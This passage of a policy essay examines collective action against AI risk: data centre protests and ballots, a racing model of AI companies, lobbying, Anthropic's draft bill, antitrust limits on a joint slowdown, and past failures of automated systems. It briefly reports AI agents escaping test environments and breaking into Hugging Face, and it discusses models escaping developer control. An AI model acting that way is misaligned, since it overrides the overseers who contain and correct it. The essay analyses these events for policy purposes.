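In early 2025, a resident of Coweta County, Georgia, read that a developer wanted to build Project Sail, a data centre of more than 4.9 million square feet, directly behind her home. She did not know whom to contact, so she started a Facebook group. More than 8,000 people joined, and they organised petitions, put up yard signs and went to court. Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, reports that the county board voted three to two to approve the project anyway.

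The campaign lost, but it had most of the advantages the pension savers lack. The project threatened a particular place, and its opponents lived near each other. Five named officials had to vote on it. If one of the three supporters had voted against it, the project would have failed, so residents could reasonably believe that they could change the result.

Similar campaigns have often won. By July 2026, more than 300 cities, towns and counties had banned or paused construction of hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that often runs AI, according to a count that Shah cites. In the first three months of the year, companies delayed or cancelled 75 major projects worth more than $130 billion, partly because of organised local opposition, though some of the delays may be short. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data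 centres, and Pennsylvania, Michigan and South Carolina were among the states considering one. Four days later, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states.

Local officials have personal reasons to pay attention. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) describes a wave of campaigns to remove officials before their terms end. Neuman (2026), in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*, found that the issue of data centers cuts across party lines and creates unexpected alliances. Council members therefore can't safely assume that the opponents would never have voted for them.

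The movement has reached Europe, so far on a smaller scale. On 7 November 2026, about 2,000 people marched in Dublin and 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, according to Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Others demonstrated in smaller Finnish towns and outside a Microsoft data centre near Køge in Denmark. Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of climate and local democracy groups, said it wanted to halt "the unchecked expansion of AI data centers" and stop big technology companies taking democracy hostage.

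### Why nine in ten comments were negative

American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collects 10,202 public comments about data centres from 906 local government meetings in 2026. Speakers opposed data centres in 90.5% of the comments, supported them in 7.0% and only asked questions in the rest. At 73% of the meetings, nobody spoke in favour. Excluding people who only asked questions, opposition was almost the same in counties that vote Democratic (92.4%) and Republican (93.1%).

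The 90% figure describes the people who chose to speak, and does not mean that nine in ten Americans are opposed. Take a town of 10,000 adults in which 60% oppose a data centre and 30% support it. If 1% of the opponents and 0.2% of the supporters speak at a meeting, the council hears from

0.01 × 6,000 = 60 opponents

0.002 × 3,000 = 6 supporters

and 91% of the speakers are against. Opponents would need to be only five times as likely to speak for a town that is split two to one to sound almost unanimous.

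National polls suggest a roughly similar split. Boudreau reports that 58% oppose a local data centre. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that Gallup found seven in ten opposed in May, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres, which may explain part of the difference. Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, contrasts the 51% who were receptive to a nearby data centre just over a year ago with the 75% who now say they would oppose one. Those figures come from two different polls, so the comparison probably misstates the real change. Boudreau's figures are a better guide to the trend because the same pollster asked both times.

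The comments are more useful as evidence of how strongly people feel, and they fit Olson's theory well. Residents and property owners were each 97% opposed. Union workers, who might get construction jobs, were the only group mostly in favour, with 79% of their 183 comments supportive. That is about 145 comments, or a fifth of all the support American Sentiment recorded. Both sides turned up when they had something substantial to gain or lose, and the union members already had an organisation to bring them.

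### The November ballots

A ballot measure removes much of the difficulty that Olson and Kuran described. Voting takes little time, especially for someone already at the polls, and the ballot is secret. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters decided 41 local measures about data centres and sided with limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

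| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a complete ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards development | 6 |
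| Rejected a limit on development | 1 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and certain other developments. Six earlier measures in 2026 had all gone against data centres.

Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The places that voted were also far from typical, since Ohio alone had 21 of the measures and opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. Still, the secret ballots went the same way as the public meetings, which suggests that social pressure was not silencing large numbers of supporters at the meetings.

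The effect of data centres on contests between candidates is harder to judge. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But Democrats did well almost everywhere, with a net gain of 262 seats in state legislatures by 5 November, so Brown might have won without the issue. Other politicians may still copy his campaign, because he ran against data centres and won.

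People also learn from the results what their neighbours think. Someone in Ohio who disliked a proposed data centre but assumed most people wanted the tax revenue now has evidence to the contrary. If Granovetter and Kuran are right, more people will come to the next meeting as a result. But if people respond as the students in Hong Kong did, some opponents will decide they can leave the opposition to others.

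### Water, bills, jobs and loss of control

Most of the organised opposition concerns the effects of the data centres themselves. Water use came up in 36% of the comments that American Sentiment collected, quality of life in 34% and a lack of transparency in 33%. Only 21% mentioned AI. That figure includes every kind of remark about AI, so the share expressing worry about losing control of it must be smaller. National worries about data centres are similar. In the September poll that Boudreau describes, 44% named energy use and higher utility costs as a top concern, 38% water and 24% secrecy and residents' lack of a say.

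People raise two different concerns about jobs. In about 13% of the comments, people complained that data centres create few jobs, an objection to how little the town gets in return. Fear that AI will take jobs is far more common nationally. In June 2026, 71% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone with that fear might oppose a data centre even if it employed thousands of people.

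Many Americans worry about losing control of AI when pollsters raise it. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, however, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The ABC News poll asked about the level of risk rather than concern, and a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems. Eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

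The concern that matters most for a slow loss of control is widespread, but it has produced much less organised opposition than concerns about water and electricity have, as Olson's rule would predict. A town can vote on a data centre, and its residents will notice if they win. There are no local hearings on whether an AI company's next model should go ahead, and a person who helps prevent a catastrophe benefits no more than each of the eight billion people who did nothing.

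### Does opposition to data centres spread to AI?

Some researchers doubt that opposition to data centres has much to do with AI. Andy Masley, whose review of the polling appears in TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026), concluded that the backlash is mainly about costs and noise. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that people's beliefs and party had little effect on their views of data centres. If this is right, companies can answer most of the objections without changing their AI, by paying for their own power stations, recycling their water and building further from houses.

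Bapna disagrees and argues that the backlash reflects both the way companies build data centres and a growing distrust of what runs inside them. Some evidence supports this. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centres, and this distrust was a key predictor of wanting regulation. AI and data centres have also become less popular over the same period. Boudreau reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably fell from 49% in December 2025 to 42% by September 2026, while the share who viewed it unfavourably rose from 41% to 51%. Views were more negative in the Midwest and in rural areas, where much of the building is happening.

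That evidence does not show which attitude influenced the other. Fear of unemployment or news of misbehaving AI agents could have turned people against both AI and data centres. Rural Americans also differ from other Americans in ways that have nothing to do with data centres. The evidence would be more convincing if local groups won their own disputes and then started to campaign for rules on AI itself.

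Such groups would have some advantages. The 8,000 people in the Coweta County group already have a way to reach each other and experience of petitions and lawsuits, so a second campaign would take less work than the first. But many of them joined to protect their homes. According to Boudreau, 55% of Americans use AI at least once a week. A group that began to campaign against AI might lose members who use it and only want it built somewhere else. A campaign for independent safety standards would be less likely to drive members away, because few people oppose such standards.

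Local opposition could slow AI down even if none of the protesters care about its dangers, because companies need somewhere to put their computers. For now, a developer blocked by a local ban can usually try elsewhere, since the United States has more than 3,000 counties and many times that number of cities and towns. Statewide moratoria are harder to avoid, and a national one would be harder still, although companies could then build abroad. How far such limits would reduce the danger also depends on what companies do with the computers they already have. If a town in Ohio blocked the data centre that the pension firm had planned to use, the firm could rent computers in another state and go on trading as before.

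## Why companies and governments may keep going

Suppose the pension savers do organise, and their representatives meet the firm's directors. The directors accept the economist's findings. They say they would gladly give up the AI if the other three big pension firms gave up theirs, and the directors of those firms say the same. Even if all the directors mean this, all four firms could keep using their AI.

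### A race between four companies

Imagine four companies developing a risky kind of AI. Each gains 10 by continuing (the unit could be billions of dollars). Each company that continues also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every one of the four 500. A single company faces these figures:

Gain from continuing: 10

Its own expected loss: 0.01 × 500 = 5

Expected loss to all four: 0.01 × 4 × 500 = 20

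The company comes out 5 ahead, so it continues, although its decision leaves the four companies 10 worse off in total. If all four do the same, each gains 10 but faces about a 4% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 20. Every company would be better off if they all stopped, but one that stops alone gives up 10 to reduce its own expected loss by 5.

If each company adds 3 percentage points instead, its own expected loss is 15, which is more than it gains. Even a purely self-interested company therefore stops.

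| Risk one company adds | Its own expected loss | Expected loss to all four | What a selfish company does | What is best for the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | 8 | Continues | Continue |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | Continues | Stop |
| 3% | 15 | 60 | Stops | Stop |

A selfish company stops when the risk it adds is above 2%, but the four companies as a group would want it to stop at anything above 0.5%. Competitive pressure does harm when the risk is between those two figures, because the company keeps going against the group's interest. With 20 companies, the group's limit would fall to 0.1% while the selfish limit stayed at 2%, so companies could make harmful decisions over a wider range of risks.

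The model leaves out people outside the four companies, who would suffer in a disaster but also gain from better AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Including the public could make continuing look better or worse.

The bottom row of the table supports the view of people like Richard Ngo and Carl Shulman, who expect companies and governments to respond to a danger that threatens them too. Selfishness alone doesn't explain why someone would continue at 3%, so a pessimist needs a further explanation.

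### Optimism and fatalism

A company may keep going because it underestimates the risk. If it adds 3% to the risk but believes it adds 1%, it expects to lose 5 and carries on. This can happen even when most companies judge the risk well. Suppose the true figure is 3% and the four companies estimate 1%, 2.5%, 3.5% and 5%. Their average is right and three of them stop, but the most optimistic one continues. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

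The people who run AI companies are probably more optimistic than average, because people who think the work is far too dangerous are less likely to start or invest in such a company. People also adjust their beliefs to suit their work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

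A company that accepts the 3% figure may still continue if it thinks its rivals will cause the disaster anyway. Call the chance of that q. The company's own contribution matters only if its rivals don't cause the disaster first, so its expected loss is

(1 − q) × 0.03 × 500 = 15 × (1 − q)

which is less than 10 once q is more than a third. Such a company has to be very gloomy about its rivals, but it doesn't have to be certain.

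A milder belief has the same effect. Suppose that when one company stops, its customers and engineers move to a rival, which then adds 2 of the 3 percentage points of risk. Stopping would then remove only 1 point, worth 5 to the company, so it continues. If it also thinks it is more careful than the rival, it may conclude that it makes the world safer by continuing.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they left. People who resign may not be typical of their colleagues,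 but Amodei argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments.

The belief that rivals won't stop can be self-fulfilling. If each of the four companies expects the others to keep going, all four will. By the same logic, good evidence that the others will stop could change every company's decision at once.

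### Lobbying and regulatory capture

In the first version of the race, where each company adds 1 percentage point of risk, a government could stop all four by imposing a fine of slightly more than 5 on any that continue. The companies therefore have a strong reason to influence the government. Regulatory capture happens when officials who are supposed to restrain an industry come to serve it instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson's theory explains why they can succeed. A few companies share the gains from a weak rule, while the losses are spread across millions of people, who each have little reason to follow the legislation.

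AI companies spend a lot on politics. Meta reported spending about $26 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main donors. The group wants one national set of AI rules instead of different laws in each state. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

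These sums don't measure how much influence the companies have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies wanted the ban. That September California passed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans. But in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused. The companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic supported SB 53, including its exemption for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

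Some critics go further and suspect that companies' warnings about AI are a form of capture, meant to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with the technology. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that this is clearly false, because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

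Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, perhaps without noticing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

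### The bill that Anthropic drafted

In June 2026 Amodei said that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

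Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to make its case to a federal court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

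Outside evaluators would check the companies and their models. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A company could hire the evaluator known for being the most lenient, without having to bribe anyone.

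Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill is worse overall than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July and which would set standards for evaluators and license them. He grants that Anthropic's draft is better on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had openly advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft would override state laws such as SB 53. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law each time the rules needed to be stronger.

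The draft is weaker evidence of capture than it may appear, because nobody in government had adopted it and it would impose some duties that federal law does not. By 20 October, after days of criticism, Anthropic had called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. But critics were able to respond because the draft leaked. If it had stayed private, lawmakers might have heard mostly from the company that wrote it.

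This bill would pose little legal risk to the pension firm. Its savers stand to lose £2 billion, well above the bill's damage threshold, but over decades and through lawful trades. The case involves no weapon, cyberattack or escape, so the Commerce Department would have no grounds to go to court.

Other proposals are stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Giving up those laws may be reasonable if the federal rules are strong, but it is a bad trade if they are weak, because people could no longer turn to state legislatures, which have so far been more willing than Congress to act.

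### The argument about China

Governments also face the problem in the model. A country that slows its own AI companies gives up economic and military gains, and it may expect a rival to create the danger anyway. In US policy, the rival is usually China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI. The Trump administration has insisted that American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for regulation. By November his tone had softened, and he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

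The argument assumes that China would not slow down too, and that even a limited American slowdown would let it catch up. The second assumption depends on the size of the lead. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. Anthropic's paper says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. That is a reason to protect the lead, but it also means that they could give up some of it and stay ahead. Amodei makes this point when he says that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the US lead. If the two countries were level, an American slowdown that China didn't match would put the US behind, and the argument for continuing would be much stronger.

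A lead is also worth less if the leader can't control what it builds. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the idea that the United States must beat China. It quotes Amodei, who wants to help the United States partly because he fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI to watch everyone. Bengio rejects the race altogether because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

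Bengio also recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Later nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow worked better, partly because satellites could count missile silos. Verifying that a country has slowed its AI research would be harder, since much of the evidence is inside ordinary-looking data centres.

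### Is a joint slowdown illegal?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models without stopping it. As a first step, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

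Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in favour on the same day. In the model's terms, the companies were telling each other that they might stop if the others did. Six days later, subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would otherwise require, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. As earlier evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked governments to support a global slowdown and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing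 down on its own or asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies control its safety.

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just state similar opinions in public. If they can show that, a safety motive may not be much of a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that companies cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

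Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. His worry is reasonable, since four companies allowed to agree to release models more slowly could also use their meetings to keep prices high or shut out a fifth.

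Regulators could publish guidance on what the companies may discuss and agree to, without granting any exemption. This could help a great deal with some kinds of cooperation, such as telling each other about dangerous incidents or agreeing on how to test a model, which do not obviously restrict what customers can buy. An agreement to improve models more slowly is much closer to what the law exists to prevent.

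Even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, private customers can still sue, as the September lawsuit shows, and claim three times their losses. Congress could exempt such plans from antitrust law, or it could require every company to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Antitrust law therefore blocks one route to a joint slowdown and leaves the choice mostly to governments that are worried about China.

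### Employees who object

AI companies need researchers who are hard to replace, so employees have some leverage that the public does not. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. Many of those employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. Employees have also used their leverage to restrain their company. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military after thousands of employees signed a protest letter and some resigned.

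Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other people had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

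*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. Four days after the resignation, Amodei proposed slowing down. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Amodei gave two other reasons: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style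 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

On 8 October Bengio urged people who truly prioritise safety to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers. But he also acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the main reason to stay.

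After writing about power-seeking AI for years as an outsider, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would join Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Someone in that job can change a model that millions of people use, which few outside critics can do.

If the worried people leave, those who remain will also be less worried on average. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously concerned about safety. If 20 of them resign and two of their 20 replacements share the concern, the number falls to 12. The company may then find it easier to carry on. Leaving does more good if it informs people who can act, or if the company can't easily fill the post. Benton's move may do some of both, since he is joining METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems, and will use what he learned at Anthropic to make independent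 checks work.

Researchers who resign one at a time also have little effect. If one leaves a company for reasons of conscience, a rival gains a little ground. Researchers at every leading company could avoid this by promising to leave together, but they would have to trust people who work for their competitors. Their leverage may also be shrinking, since AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to Amodei.

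Employees who stay can report what they see, and the law now protects some of them. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as the one in Anthropic's draft bill and covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the responsible people inside the company. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously and give those who do monthly updates on the company's response.

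These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might have to rely on California's older law, which protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal, but much of what worries people at AI companies is legal. On 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but that protection also depends on someone having broken a rule. An analyst at the pension firm who can see that lawful trades are hurting savers would get little help from any of these laws.

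### What gives companies a reason to correct faults

Companies do sometimes stop without being ordered to. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. A company that can't control its agents may lose customers and staff and have to pay for the damage.

Liability changes the sums in the race directly. At 1% risk, a company ignores the 1,500 that a disaster would cost the other three. If a court would make it pay them 600, its expected loss rises from 5 to

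0.01 × (500 + 600) = 11

and it stops. The court doesn't have to make it pay for everything. In this example, just over a third of the harm to others is enough.

Companies can face large bills for the harm they cause. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. The authors had a list of the books, and the law set damages for each one. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in will test what happens when the damage is harder to price. In the largest disasters, the damages could exceed what a company is able to pay. If losing 500 would already bankrupt it, the threat of having to pay another 1,500 would make no difference.

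Insurance can help, because a company pays for it before anything goes wrong. An insurer facing a 1% chance of paying out 1,500 would charge at least 15, more than the company gains from continuing. Insurers can also insist on inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in the United States in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when boilers often exploded.

For this to work with AI, someone has to make companies buy the insurance, and insurers have to be willing to sell it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A business that can't get cover has a reason to be careful about adopting AI, but it has no insurer to inspect it. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, so governments would have to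 deal with the worst risks in some other way.

Customers can punish a careless company much faster than a court can. A bank that finds an AI agent changing its records can cancel the contract that week. Amodei hopes to use this pressure to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The pressure works best when a fault harms the paying customer. But customers also want better products sooner, and the plaintiffs in the antitrust case are suing over the prospect of getting them later.

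Reputation protects people only against faults that someone can trace to a company. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill had the text and knew which company wrote it, and they got a promise of changes within days. The pension firm has an excellent reputation because its savers judge it by the balances on their statements. An insurer that had guaranteed what those balances would buy in retirement would have its own money at risk, so it would have a reason to check the trades long before the savers retired.

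## How institutions have handled faulty automated systems

Governments and companies have dealt with faulty software for decades, and courts and inquiries have documented some of the failures in detail. In each of the six cases compared here, a computer system harmed people or put them in danger, and someone complained. One correction took four days and another took almost 20 years.

Only one of the six systems, Waymo's driverless cars, runs mainly on AI. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model for part of its work, and the other four were ordinary software.

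### Three faults that lasted for years

In 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned British company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were contractually liable for missing money. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist, and many subpostmasters paid the Post Office out of their savings to cover them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

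Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in north Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published seven similar stories. The Post Office kept saying that its Horizon accounting software was reliable. In 2013 a barrister warned the company that its expert witness had not told courts about known bugs, but it kept defending the convictions. It stopped prosecuting subpostmasters in 2015 but still denied the fault when 555 of them sued it together. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat.

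Compensation has been slow too. The 555 won £57.75 million, but most of it went on the costs of the case. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates made the scandal famous. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of claims and paid out more than £1.7 billion. Police were waiting for the rest of the public inquiry's findings before recommending any charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal).

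Australia's Robodebt scheme rested on a much simpler mistake. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using tax records to find people who had received too much welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly. Take a student who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half with no income and a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400, she appears to owe

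13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$3,900

although she was entitled to every payment. An expert witness explained in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. Ministers replied that the system was working. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court that could have settled it for everyone. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid.

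Under Australia's robodebt scheme, officials wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (InQld, 2023). The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. Victims shared about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

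The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance. If parents made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, the authority could demand the whole year's money back, often tens of thousands of euros. The compensation scheme for these parents covers benefits from as early as 2005, but the authority only began using a self-learning model to score applications for risk in 2013. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model affected who came under suspicion, but officials and judges applied the harsh repayment rule.

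In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Their lawyer complained, and in 2017 the national ombudsman found that the authority had treated them unfairly. That year one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate them, but it did not. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019, after a long campaign by journalists and two members of parliament. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Victims can claim at least €30,000 each.

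### Two quick withdrawals

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked them in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a formula to fit each school's results to those of earlier years. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was unlikely to get it. Small classes mostly kept their teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous, and this helped private schools.

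A parliamentary committee warned in July that the grading formula could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils. When A-level pupils got their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. The education secretary promised "no U-turn, no change", but he reversed the decision on 17 August, six days after Scotland had abandoned a similar formula. Pupils then received the higher of the formula's grade and their teachers' prediction. They got no money, but the government lifted limits on university places to make room for them. The replacement was also flawed, as the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, probably more because teachers were generous than because pupils were better.

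Waymo also withdrew from freeways quickly, but took longer to fix the problem. On 11 April 2026 one of its driverless cars drove past a closure sign into freeway roadworks in Phoenix, and five more such events followed on 19 April. The company's safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving while it made changes, according to a federal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

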